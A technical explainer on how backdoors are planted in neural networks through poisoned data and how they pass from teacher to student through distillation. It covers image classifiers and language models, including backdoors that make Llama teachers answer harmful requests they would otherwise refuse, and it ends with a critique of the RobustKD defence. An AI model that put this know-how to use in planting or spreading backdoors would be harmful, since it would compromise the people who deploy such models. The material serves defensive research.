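# Removing backdoors from neural networks by masked feature distillation

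## Backdoors, feature maps and distillation

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its user expects. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers. One family of defences against backdoors uses distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to copy another (the teacher). The defender sets up the training so that the student copies the useful part of the teacher's internal activity but not the backdoor.

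### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the example that much later work builds on. They trained a network to find American traffic signs in photographs and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Before training, they copied some of the images, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to the bottom of each sign, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They did not change the network's architecture. After training on the original and altered images, the network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

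Nothing in the training procedure has to change for this to work, because training lowers the error on whatever examples the data contain. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, write the attacker's objective as the average, over clean examples x with true label y, of two losses:

L(M(x), y) + L(M(x + δ), t)

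Here M is the network, δ is the trigger, t is the attacker's target class and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives high probability to the given label. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary images, and the second rewards the answer t when the trigger is present. The two terms hardly conflict because ordinary images almost never contain the trigger, so a network can treat it as a reliable sign of t without changing the rest of its behaviour.

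A test on clean images measures only the first term. The sign detector trained without a backdoor averaged 90.0% on clean images, and the one with the yellow-square backdoor averaged 89.3%. A third network, whose trigger was a flower sticker, scored 90.2%, slightly better than the one without a backdoor. A user who downloads a backdoored network has no clean version to compare it with, and the test images contain no stickers to trigger the backdoor.

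Some later attacks blend a faint pattern over the entire image or warp it slightly, which is harder to spot than a patch. Clean-label attacks put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so an inspector finds no mislabelled images. The poisoned share of the training data can be small. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, tested shares from 0.1% to 10%.

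### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers use two numbers to evaluate a network that may have a backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the attacker's target class. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Researchers usually leave images of the target class out of the ASR, since a correct answer on those would count as a successful attack. Even a clean network's ASR is not exactly zero, because it misclassifies a few images as the target class, so *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports both numbers for a clean network alongside the backdoored one.

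A defence has to report both ASR and clean accuracy, because it can easily lower ASR by ruining the network. A classifier that labels every image "warning sign" has an ASR of zero in the stop-sign attack. Real defences can also have this problem. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that filter poisoned images out of a training set, rather than use distillation, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One method, FLARE, cut the ASR of four attacks from around 90% to between 5% and 10%, but networks trained on the filtered data had a clean accuracy of only 46% to 55%, compared with about 95% for undefended networks. Papers often omit clean accuracy. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 65% of those from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences reported ASR,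 while only about 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy.

It is better to report ASR and clean accuracy separately, because a combined score can hide a large loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues use a rating that adds the fall in ASR, subtracts the fall in clean accuracy, adds one and halves the result, so a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. By this formula, FLARE scores about 0.73 against Narcissus, one of the four attacks, even though the resulting network misclassifies nearly half of all ordinary images.

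Even together, these two measures miss some failures. Suppose a defended network reads a stop sign with a sticker as a warning sign. The attack has failed by the definition of ASR, but the car still does not stop. Wu and colleagues therefore add robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to their true class. Robust accuracy and ASR cannot add up to more than 100%. On data sets with many classes, they found that the sum is often well below that, which means the defence breaks the link to the target class without restoring the right answer.

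### Feature maps

The defences in this family work on what happens inside the network. Each layer of a convolutional network slides a set of small filters over its input and computes how strongly each filter responds at each position. These responses are called activations, and a layer's activations for one image form its feature map, an array of shape C × H × W, where C is the number of channels (one per filter) and H and W are the height and width of the grid. In a small digit classifier that Gu and colleagues also attacked, the second convolutional layer produces a feature map of 32 × 8 × 8, or 2,048 numbers. The last layers of a network turn the final feature map into one score per class.

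Backdoors can leave visible traces in a network's feature maps. Gu and colleagues averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored sign detector, once over clean images and once over triggered ones. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the other neurons. The researchers then multiplied the weights leading into those groups and retrained from the resulting network. The retrained network made more errors on triggered images, which is good evidence that these neurons produce the backdoor behavior rather than merely being active when it occurs.

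A defender cannot remove every backdoor by setting a few channels to zero, because the trace appears in different places in different networks. Gu and colleagues found filters devoted to the trigger in the first layer of the digit classifier but not in the first layer of the sign detector. Later attackers have also tried to hide the trace, and Abad and colleagues list attacks that are stealthy in the feature maps, in the weights, or everywhere at once. A channel may also serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task, in which case removing it lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

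### Distillation from outputs and from features

Distillation began as a way to make networks smaller. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network on the class probabilities that a large one produces. Their argument was that the probabilities of the wrong answers carry information too: a picture of a BMW has little chance of passing for a garbage truck, but far more than of passing for a carrot. These small probabilities have almost no influence on training unless something enlarges them, and that is the job of the temperature τ in the softmax function, which turns the class scores z into probabilities q:

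q_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

Take scores of 8, 4 and 0 for three classes. At τ = 1 the probabilities are about 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003, which is nearly a plain label. At τ = 4 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the ranking of the wrong answers now matters to the loss. The student learns to match these softened probabilities at the same temperature, and usually the true labels as well:

L = L_hard + α L_soft

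L_hard is the cross-entropy with the true labels at τ = 1, L_soft is the cross-entropy with the teacher's softened probabilities, and α sets the balance between them. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients of the soft term by a factor of τ², so Hinton and colleagues multiply it by τ² to compensate. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained alone and 74 when trained with the soft targets.

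In one of their experiments, they removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set once they had corrected its bias against that class. So a student can acquire behaviour on inputs it never saw in training. Whether a backdoor transfers this way depends on the attack. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* that distillation on clean data usually eliminates artificial triggers, but their own attack uses patterns that occur naturally in clean images, and its attack success rate stayed above 96%.

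Copying outputs has a limit. A very good teacher's answers are close to the true labels, so the student gains little from them that the labels would not give. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, had the student match a hidden layer of the teacher as well. Their student on CIFAR-10 had about 2.5 million parameters and an accuracy of 91.61%, against 90.18% for a teacher with about 9 million. This is feature distillation, and Heo, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Overhaul of Feature Distillation*, put its many versions into one general loss:

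L_distill = d(T_t(F_t), T_s(F_s))

F_t and F_s are the teacher's and student's feature maps for the same image. The transforms T_t and T_s bring the two maps to a common size, and the feature distance d measures how far apart the transformed maps are.

The transforms are necessary because networks of different widths have feature maps of different shapes. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced the WRN family, which many backdoor experiments use. The name WRN 28-4 means 28 convolutional layers, each four times as wide as in the basic design. Its last group of layers produces a 256 × 8 × 8 map, while the last group of the smaller WRN 16-2 produces a 128 × 8 × 8 map, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. The usual remedy is to leave the teacher's map unchanged and let T_s be a 1 × 1 convolution, which uses trainable weights to compute 256 weighted sums of the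 student's 128 values at each of the 64 positions. The defender can drop this extra layer afterwards. The common choice for d is the sum of squared differences.

The transforms can also do more than match feature map sizes. One common choice collapses the channels into a single attention map, which shows where in the image a layer responds most. Masks were used in distillation before they were used in backdoor defence. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a method, meant only to improve the student, that blanks out random positions in the student's feature map and trains two extra layers to recover the teacher's map from what remains.

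Heo and colleagues consider it a defect when the transform T_t loses information, except for negative activations that the teacher's next step sets to zero. Copying these is harmful, so their transform and distance largely skip them. Backdoor defences extend this exception by treating some of the information in the teacher's features as harmful and designing the transform to lose it. Backdoors, unlike negative numbers, are not easy to recognise.

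### Compression and repair

Distillation enters backdoor defence in two settings, and the poisoned network plays opposite roles in them.

In compression, the poisoned network is the teacher. A company might download a large classifier from a public site and want a small one for a phone or a car. RobustKD, a method by Chen and colleagues, is meant for this case. For example, they use it to distil a WRN 28-4 with 5.87 million parameters into a WRN 16-2 with 0.70 million. The student is a new network that starts without a backdoor, so the defence has to keep it from learning one from the teacher's features.

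In repair, the poisoned network is the student. The defender wants to remove the backdoor but keep the network, and needs a teacher that is less affected by the backdoor. The teacher is usually a copy of the same network after fine-tuning, a short further round of training on clean data. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) established this approach. Since teacher and student have the same architecture, their feature maps are already the same size. The weakness of this approach is that the teacher can retain part of the backdoor, because it is derived from the poisoned network. Fine-tuning alone reduced the average ASR of six attacks from 99% to only 37%. Repair also doesn't make the network smaller, so Chen and colleagues treat compression as a separate problem.

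The defender has much the same resources in both settings. They have the poisoned network's weights, so they can inspect its feature maps. They also have a clean subset, a small set of trusted examples without triggers. Li and colleagues assume this subset is 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The defender does not know the trigger or the target class.

Without the trigger, a defender can measure clean accuracy but not ASR, so a defence tuned using the ASR relies on information its user will not have. The clean subset may also be hard to obtain. Abad and colleagues consider access to clean training data unrealistic for people who download a finished model, and suggest images of the same kind from elsewhere as a fairer assumption. It is also hard to be sure that the images are clean. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of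 the poisoned images whose labels were correct, and in which five defences that depend on a clean set failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. These problems do not rule the defences out, but their published results assume favourable conditions.

Every method in the family has to settle what to suppress, how strongly to suppress it, and which distance to use when matching the remaining features. The method may suppress single activations, entire channels or regions of the image. Since the defender has no triggered images, this choice must be based on indirect signs, such as unusually uneven activations or a disagreement between the network and its fine-tuned copy. Suppressing too little leaves the ASR high, while suppressing too much removes useful features and lowers clean accuracy. The distance determines which differences between teacher and student count as errors. For example,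 a distance on attention maps does not depend on which channel a response comes from, so a backdoor that only rearranges activity among channels would add nothing to the distillation loss.

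## How backdoors pass from teacher to student

When distillation is used to compress a model, the student can pick up its teacher's backdoor without ever seeing the trigger. The distillation loss compares teacher and student only on clean images, so it does not directly control how the student reacts to a trigger. That reaction depends on what the student had to learn to match the teacher on clean images.

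Suppose one channel of a poisoned teacher network for traffic signs responds only to the trigger, a yellow square. Its activations on clean images are all near zero, so the student can match them by never responding. But if the channel also responds to the yellow of ordinary warning signs, the student must copy it to match the teacher on clean images, and the copy will probably respond to the yellow square too. If the student's last layers also count that response towards the attacker's class, the backdoor has passed to the student.

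### Three attacks under ordinary feature distillation

Chen and colleagues measured how much of a backdoor survives feature distillation when nobody defends against it. They compared three attacks:

- CKD, from the same research group, makes the trigger push a group of the teacher's neurons towards a fixed value.
- The latent backdoor attack links the trigger to features in a middle layer, so that the backdoor survives when someone adapts the network to a new task.
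- The hidden trigger attack adjusts the poisoned images until their features resemble those of the target class.

The table gives the student's ASR in per cent. GTSRB is a set of traffic-sign photographs, and Flower-17 contains 17 species of flower.

| Data set | Teacher → student | CKD | Latent backdoor | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WRN 28-4 → WRN 16-2 | 96.14 | 74.52 | 22.36 |
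| CIFAR-100 | WRN 28-4 → ResNet 56 | 95.36 | 74.36 | 20.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pyramid-200 → WRN 28-4 | 96.34 | 75.29 | 21.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pyramid-200 → Pyramid-110 | 93.52 | 76.81 | 23.87 |
| GTSRB | WRN 28-4 → WRN 16-2 | 93.08 | 75.21 | 20.55 |
| GTSRB | WRN 28-4 → ResNet 56 | 93.54 | 75.67 | 23.62 |
| GTSRB | Pyramid-200 → WRN 28-4 | 95.13 | 71.52 | 19.25 |
| GTSRB | Pyramid-200 → Pyramid-110 | 96.31 | 77.85 | 21.36 |
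| Flower-17 | Pyramid-200 → WRN 28-4 | 76.24 | 71.34 | 16.57 |
| Flower-17 | Pyramid-200 → Pyramid-110 | 82.45 | 80.26 | 15.89 |
| ImageNet | Pyramid-200 → WRN 28-4 | 54.87 | 49.63 | 6.27 |
| ImageNet | Pyramid-200 → Pyramid-110 | 55.42 | 50.31 | 7.34 |

How much of a backdoor a student inherits depends much more on the attack than on the student. On CIFAR-100, the small WRN 16-2 student inherits about as much of each backdoor as a larger student does. The students' clean accuracy stays within six points of their teachers', so a user would notice nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore tested RobustKD only against CKD and the latent backdoor attack, and it cut the attack success rate on the WRN 16-2 student to below 5%.

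The figures are approximate. In a second set of results for the same WRN pair on CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues report 90.17% for CKD and 80.46% for the latent backdoor attack. The comparison also leaves out the teachers' own ASR for the hidden trigger attack, so a weaker backdoor in the teacher could explain part of the gap.

The most likely explanation for the rest is that CKD and the latent backdoor attack tie the trigger to intermediate features that clean inputs also use, and feature distillation trains the student to copy those features. If an attack doesn't change how the teacher responds to clean images, the student can't learn the backdoor by copying those responses.

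A student can have a high ASR without having inherited a backdoor, because some triggers exploit weaknesses left by ordinary training and push even a clean network towards a chosen class. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, argue that several attacks on distillation owe much of their success to such triggers. Reporting a clean network's ASR on the same triggers would control for this. Chen and colleagues' transfer results lack this control, which matters most for CKD and the latent backdoor attack because both optimise their triggers. Checking the teacher can also miss a backdoor. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025) describes backdoors that stay dormant in the teacher and become active only in its students, even when the distillation data are clean.

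### Backdoors that clean images support

Lee and colleagues tested the explanation about shared features more directly in October 2026. They poisoned ResNet50 classifiers on ImageNet and distilled them into smaller ResNet18 students, using the teacher's outputs on clean images. Four attacks with artificial triggers (a patch, a blended image, a reflection and a warp) had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 97% in the teacher and less than 1% in the student. For two versions of their own attack, which uses natural patterns, the ASR fell by less than four percentage points from teacher to student.

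They then looked for the channels responsible by finding, for each attack, the four that contributed most to the target class on triggered images. They ranked these channels by their contribution on 20,000 ordinary images. The channels ranked around the bottom 1% in the teacher with the warp trigger, and at the 28th and 79th percentiles in the teachers with naturally occurring triggers. The blended trigger's channels ranked at the 21st percentile, not far below the 28th, but the gap widens to the 22nd against the 52nd when the top eight channels are counted. The pattern supports the explanation, although it is a correlation across a handful of attacks.

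The choice of distillation images can determine whether the backdoor passes to the student. When Lee and colleagues used images from 50 ImageNet classes including the target class, the students' attack success rate (ASR) was 94.7% for one version and almost 100% for the other. Without the target class, it was zero. They conclude that the student needs clean examples that support the backdoor, but a student may also simply never choose a class it hasn't seen. In another test, the backdoor survived even though the distillation images were too poor to teach the student its normal task. The images were computer-generated, and the student's clean accuracy was only about 15%, but its ASR was still at least 94.8%.

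Relying less on the teacher helped substantially in only one of the two versions of the attack. Lee and colleagues lowered the weight of the teacher's outputs in the loss from 0.7 to 0.5 in a smaller pair of networks. The attack success rate fell from 94.8% to 52.5% for the version that uses a patch of the image, but only from 99.0% to 94.8% for the version that uses the image's broad frequency content.

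### Distillation without the original data

A defender may have no clean images, for example because the originals are private medical records. Data-free distillation uses synthetic or unrelated images instead. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested three such methods against ten backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. Depending on the method, three to eight of the ten triggers reached an ASR above 90% in the student. When they instead distilled the same kind of teacher on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, no trigger had an ASR much above 11%.

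They propose two causes. One is bad input. Some data-free methods generate images by searching for those on which teacher and student disagree most:

max over x of D_KL(T(x) ‖ S(x))

T(x) and S(x) are the class probabilities that the teacher and student give for image x, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. At the start, the student does not respond to the trigger, so adding it to an image changes only the teacher's output. This increases the divergence, so the search can drift towards images that resemble triggered ones. The student then trains on these images with the teacher's poisoned outputs. Hong and colleagues show that this can happen, but not that it must. A detector they built also flagged some of the synthetic images as resembling triggered ones.

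The other cause is bad supervision. One of the three methods cuts its training images out of a single large photograph, and the teacher plays no part in choosing them. Backdoors still passed to the student, with an ASR of 99.6% for a small grid pattern in the corner. The teacher's soft probabilities on these unfamiliar images must have carried enough information for the student to learn the backdoor, even though nobody had added a trigger to the images.

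Not every trigger transfers this way. With one of the methods that generate images, the student's ASR was 96.9% for the corner grid but 0% for a wave-like signal spread across the image. Hong and colleagues suggest that triggers must be confined to a small region to transfer, although in their results a watermark they describe as distributed reached 93.9%. The teacher's architecture also matters. The corner grid's ASR fell from 96.9% to 4.6% when they replaced the 16-layer teacher with a 40-layer one.

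Their defence has one part for each cause. During distillation, it shuffles channels in the teacher's last few layers and gives less weight to images whose predicted class stays the same after the shuffle, since a backdoor often depends on only a few channels. Later, it searches for a disturbance that changes the student's predictions on most images and trains the student to ignore it. For the corner grid, shuffling alone cut the ASR from 87.8% to 0.3%, while the later step alone left it at 76.2%. For the watermark, shuffling alone left the ASR at 57.0%, the later step alone left it at 44.1%, and the two together left it at 22.5%. Bad input seems to explain most of the grid's transfer, while both causes probably contribute to the watermark's.

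### Language models and rare triggers

In a language model, the trigger is usually a word or phrase in the prompt, and the ASR is the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) used Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, to distil six backdoored versions of Llama 2. The backdoors made the teachers answer harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. The students' ASRs ranged from 0.7% to 5.7%. Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, with ASRs of 10% to 37%, but the sixth had an ASR of 93.3%, which fell to 2.0% in its student.

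De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the triggers. Attackers choose unusual tokens (words or pieces of words) so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident. These tokens appeared in only about 1% of the Alpaca instructions, so the student had almost no chance to observe their effect. Triggers made of several common tokens transferred much better, with an ASR of up to about 60% in students. The full combination rarely occurs in ordinary text, so the teacher still looks normal, but each token on its own slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities towards the attacker's behaviour, and the student learns these shifts. When the researchers increased the share of training examples containing at least one of the tokens, more of the backdoor transferred.

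Some of those students became less safe in general, which inflates their ASR. A Qwen2.5 student answered 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it. A harmless backdoor that made the model reply in French gives clearer evidence. The students' ASR was 50% to 69%, and without the trigger they replied in French at most 3.3% of the time.

Transfer also depends on how much of the teacher's output the student trains on. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (October 2026), Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues gave teachers a backdoor that made them refuse ordinary requests. Students trained on text that the teachers had written refused 1.7% of triggered prompts on average, no more than before distillation. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities for each next token refused 20.5% on average and 85.5% in the worst case, a Gemma model with a trigger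 made of common words. No student was trained on backdoor examples.

But rarity cannot be the whole explanation. The same Gemma student still refused 41.5% to 46% of the time when the triggers were a made-up word and two arbitrary five-digit numbers. It started from the same base model as its teacher, which may have helped it inherit the teacher's hidden changes. A smaller Gemma student refused only 17% to 27% of the time with those triggers. Mansurov and colleagues ran most settings only once, so the exact figures could change if the experiments were repeated.

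A common way of measuring attack success rate (ASR) misses this kind of transfer completely. It counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains the attacker's exact sentence. Every student scored 0% by that measure because the students refused in their own words.

### When the student writes its own training text

In on-policy distillation, the student answers each prompt itself, and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities at each position in that answer. *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) reports that backdoors pass easily this way. A small share of the training prompts contained the trigger, but the students received no harmful answers to imitate. With the trigger in 0.5% of prompts, the students' attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 31.7% to 71.7%. With the trigger in 2% of prompts, ASR reached 89.2% for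 a Llama student, compared with 53% to 62% for three conventional kinds of distillation.

One of those conventional methods trained the student only on the teacher's written answers and still reached 56.7%. Mansurov and colleagues found almost no transfer through written answers when the prompts contained no trigger. The models and behaviours differ, so the comparison is rough, but including a few prompts with the trigger seems to make a large difference.

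To check whether the students were reinforcing their own occasional harmful answers, Fu and colleagues removed all such answers from training. The backdoor still transferred. They then gave the students the same averaged probabilities for the triggered and clean versions of each prompt, and the students behaved almost the same with and without the trigger. This is strong evidence that the teacher's probabilities carry the backdoor.

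One defence corrects the teacher's output before the student copies it, much as a mask corrects a feature map. It replaces rare words in the prompt with synonyms and compares the teacher's probabilities for the two versions. If they differ by more than a threshold, the student learns from the teacher's output for the rewritten prompt. This cut the attack success rate from 89.2% to 15.0%. Setting the threshold too low damages ordinary performance, while setting it too high lets the backdoor through. Because the method looks for rare words, it would probably miss triggers made of common ones.

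Luo, Qi and colleagues found a similar danger when developers use on-policy distillation to make a model safer (*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, 2026). Poisoning 3% of the data was enough to produce an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 70% in the student. Limiting the size of the student's updates delayed the transfer when little of the data was poisoned.

If the training data contain triggers, a student may learn the backdoor from the data rather than from its teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?* (November 2026), Sumit, Rahman and colleagues separated these possibilities by training some students on the same poisoned data without a teacher. Llama and Gemma students learned a backdoor from 150 poisoned examples alone when the trigger came at the end of the instruction. Only the smallest Qwen student needed the teacher. Gemma teachers responded to the trigger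 anywhere in the prompt, but their students responded only when it came at the end. A test that puts the trigger elsewhere could therefore miss a student's backdoor.

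## RobustKD: the mask and the variance loss

A student can pick up a backdoor by matching a poisoned teacher on clean images, so RobustKD changes the teacher's feature maps before the student matches them. Chen and colleagues add a tensor, the mask, to each map and train it to make the map's activations less spread out. They chose this goal because of a difference they found between backdoored and clean networks.

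### Why variance

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. Chen and colleagues passed 100 random CIFAR-100 images through normal networks and through networks poisoned by three attacks (CKD, the latent backdoor attack and BadNets), and computed the variance of the features for each image. The variance was clearly higher in all three backdoored networks, usually by 30% or more according to their paper.

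RobustKD looks at variance because activations reportedly become disorderly in a backdoored network. The source it cites, *Linkbreaker* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), makes a rather different observation, that planting a backdoor links the trigger to a particular cluster of neurons. This link might raise the variance if the cluster responds strongly enough, but it need not.

Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that a clean network responds to many parts of an image, while a backdoored one responds mainly to the part with the trigger. This would produce a few very large activations among many small ones, and so a high variance. The explanation makes sense for triggered images, but clean images have no trigger, and it is unclear which kind the 100 images were. If they were triggered, a defender can learn little from the finding about the clean images that the defence has to work with.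 If they were clean, the finding is relevant but the explanation does not fit it.

The evidence about triggered images is much firmer. *UNIT* (2024) identified the neurons responsible for a backdoor and compared their activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images, for eleven attacks. These neurons were far more active on the poisoned images in the backdoored networks, while the two sets of activations were indistinguishable in a clean network. However, computing this gap requires triggered images.

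*IBD-PSC* (2024) derives a result about variance that is easy to confuse with this one. It argues that in a backdoored network, the features of the target class vary more from image to image than those of any other class. The trigger has to make images from every class look like the target class, and a class with widely spread features can take in more of them. This result does not support RobustKD's method, because it concerns the spread across images of one class, while RobustKD reduces the spread within a feature map.

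The 30% figure also needs a control. Two clean networks can differ in variance just because one has larger activations overall. Training several clean networks from different random starts would show how much difference is normal, but Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison. A backdoor probably does not need high variance. When they added a variance penalty to the CKD attack, the teacher still had an ASR of 90.56%, though they do not report how far its variance fell.

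Total variance may also be too coarse a measure. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compared a language model's activations before and after the fine-tuning that planted a backdoor. The difference accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations, depending on the layer, yet it was enough to isolate features related to the backdoor. Image classifiers may behave differently, but a backdoor that accounts for so little variance could remain after a large cut in total variance, or disappear with little change in the total.

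### The algorithm

RobustKD first trains the mask and then uses the masked features to train the student.

1. The defender passes clean images through the teacher and records its feature map F at every layer that the student will match. The average map over these images becomes the starting value of a tensor p, which has the same size as F. For the last group of layers in a WRN 28-4, p contains 256 × 8 × 8 = 16,384 numbers.
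2. The defender adds the mask to the teacher's features: F′ = F + p × m. The mask coefficient m is a single number, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.2.
3. The variance loss measures the spread of the result: L_f = Var(F′).
4. The defender feeds F′ from the last of these layers into the teacher's own final classifier, B, and compares its predictions with the true labels y: L_ce = −Σ y_i log B(F′). This cross-entropy keeps the mask from destroying the features that the ordinary task needs.
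5. Training adjusts the mask to lower L_t = L_ce + L_f. It runs for 40 rounds with a learning rate of 0.001.
6. The student then trains for 300 rounds to match F′ instead of F.

The published equations leave out part of the last step. Chen and colleagues call L_t the final loss, and their pseudocode obtains the student by minimising it. But both terms of L_t depend only on the teacher's features and classifier, so changing the student's weights would not change L_t, and the student would learn nothing. The working method must also include the feature distance, d(T_t(F′), T_s(F_s)), and probably a loss on the student's own predictions.

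It is also unclear what training changes. The text describes optimising the mask, but the pseudocode searches for m and returns it. If p stayed at the average clean features and only m could change, the variance loss would push m below zero, because a positive m would add more of the average map to every map and raise the average variance. Since the experiments use m = 0.2, training presumably changes p.

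The pseudocode stops when the student's clean accuracy and ASR both change by no more than one in a million between rounds. A defender without the trigger cannot apply this rule because they cannot measure ASR.

Two smaller points matter for reproducing the method. Every matched layer has its own mask, but the variance loss and the cross-entropy both use the last layer's features. The earlier masks therefore need their own losses, or the masked features must pass through the rest of the teacher. L_t also adds its two terms without weighting them, so the balance between removing the backdoor and keeping accuracy depends partly on the scale of the teacher's activations. Doubling the activations and halving the classifier's weights would leave the predictions unchanged but make L_f four times as large.

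### A worked example

Take a feature map with only four activations:

F = (0.2, 0.4, 3.0, 0.4)

The mean is 1.0 and the variance is (0.64 + 0.36 + 4.00 + 0.36)/4 = 1.34. The third activation accounts for most of it. A mask can lower that activation and raise the others slightly. With p = (1, 1, −5, 1) and m = 0.2, the result is

F′ = (0.4, 0.6, 2.0, 0.6)

and the variance falls to 0.41.

RobustKD instead starts with p equal to the average clean features, so p is close to F for a typical image. This starting mask increases the variance, which the method is meant to reduce. With p = F and m = 0.2, every activation grows by a fifth and the variance rises to 1.93. With m = 0.6, the variance reaches 3.43.

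The general rule is

Var(F + mp) = Var(F) + 2m Cov(F, p) + m² Var(p)

Cov(F, p) is the covariance, which is positive when p tends to be high where F is high. For a positive m, the variance can fall only if the covariance is negative. In the example with p = (1, 1, −5, 1), the covariance is −3 and Var(p) is 6.75. The variance is lowest, about 0.007, when m is 0.44. When m is above 0.89, the variance is higher than it was without a mask.

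Chen and colleagues found that the defence weakens somewhat as m increases. They explain that a larger mask makes the features larger and so increases their variance. This explanation holds as long as p stays close to its starting value. If training could change p freely, m would hardly matter, because p = (1, 1, −5, 1) with m = 0.2 gives the same mask as p = (0.5, 0.5, −2.5, 0.5) with m = 0.4. Their result may therefore mean that p did not change much during training.

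The learning rate makes this plausible. Suppose the variance covers all 16,384 activations in the last layer of a WRN 28-4, and one of them is 2.4 above the mean, like the third activation in the example after the starting mask. One step of plain gradient descent on the variance loss would change its entry in p by about 0.00000006, so changing the entry by 1 at that pace would take about 17 million steps. Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the size of each step, could do it in about 1,000. Chen and colleagues do not name their optimiser, and the cross-entropy also moves p, so the actual pace is uncertain.

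They also tried another rule for applying the mask:

F′ = (1 − m)F + p × m

For p = (1, 1, −5, 1) and m = 0.2, this rule gives (0.36, 0.52, 1.40, 0.52), with a variance of 0.17. If p equals F, it leaves the features unchanged instead of enlarging them. In both cases it does better on variance, the measure that the method is built on. Chen and colleagues rejected it because it performed worse overall, so lowering the variance more does not necessarily make a better defence. They suggest that shrinking the original features loses useful knowledge.

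### Which activations the variance covers

The example treats a feature map as a list of numbers. A real map has channels and positions, and Chen and colleagues do not specify whether they take the variance over channels, positions or both. If a map has two channels and two positions, with activations (3, 3) in one channel and (0, 0) in the other, the variance of all four numbers is 2.25, but the variance within each channel is zero.

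The choice affects which backdoors the loss could penalise. A small patch in one corner may produce a high activation at one position, which raises the variance within a channel. A faint pattern blended over the whole image may instead raise a channel's activations evenly at all positions, which would raise the variance of the whole map but leave the variance within that channel unchanged.

If the mask is the same for every image, the loss cannot be on variance across images. Adding −1 to an activation on every image lowers its average but does not change that variance, so the mask would have nothing to learn from such a loss. Chen and colleagues also report a separate variance for each image, which suggests that they measure the spread within a map.

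### The distance between teacher and student

RobustKD distills features using the method of Heo and colleagues, which takes them just before a ReLU, the step that sets negative activations to zero. When a teacher activation is negative, the student's should be negative too, but it need not have the same value, since the ReLU turns both −0.5 and −4 into zero.

Heo and colleagues first limit how negative the teacher's features can be. Their margin ReLU replaces each teacher activation F_i by

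T_i = max(F_i, κ)

where κ is the average of the negative activations in that channel. They call κ the margin and write it as m, but it has nothing to do with RobustKD's m. The margin is a negative number for each channel and comes from the teacher, while RobustKD's m is a positive number that the defender chooses.

The margin κ can usually be computed without running any images through the teacher. The features often come directly from a batch normalisation layer, which rescales each channel to a mean and standard deviation learned during training. If the activations follow a normal distribution, these two numbers determine κ. For a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, κ is about −0.80.

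The partial L2 distance then compares T_i with the student's activation S_i, taken after the extra layer that matches the two sizes:

- If S_i ≤ T_i ≤ 0, the activation adds nothing to the distance.
- Otherwise it adds (T_i − S_i)².

Suppose the margin is −0.5 and the teacher's activations are (2.0, −0.3, −4.0). The margin ReLU turns them into (2.0, −0.3, −0.5). If the student's activations are (1.5, −0.9, 0.2), they add 0.25, 0 and 0.49 to the loss, totaling 0.74. The plain sum of squared differences from the teacher's original activations would be 18.25, nearly all of it from the third activation, which the loss would push toward −4 for no benefit.

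Heo and colleagues tested these changes by distilling a WRN 28-4 into a WRN 16-2 on CIFAR-100. The student's error was 27.32% without distillation and 26.37% when the loss was the plain squared difference between features at the end of each group of layers. Moving the comparison to just before the ReLU cut the error to 24.81%. A change to the batch normalisation brought it to 24.68%, and the margin and partial distance brought it to 24.08%. Changing where the features were taken from therefore reduced the error more than changing how the loss compares them.

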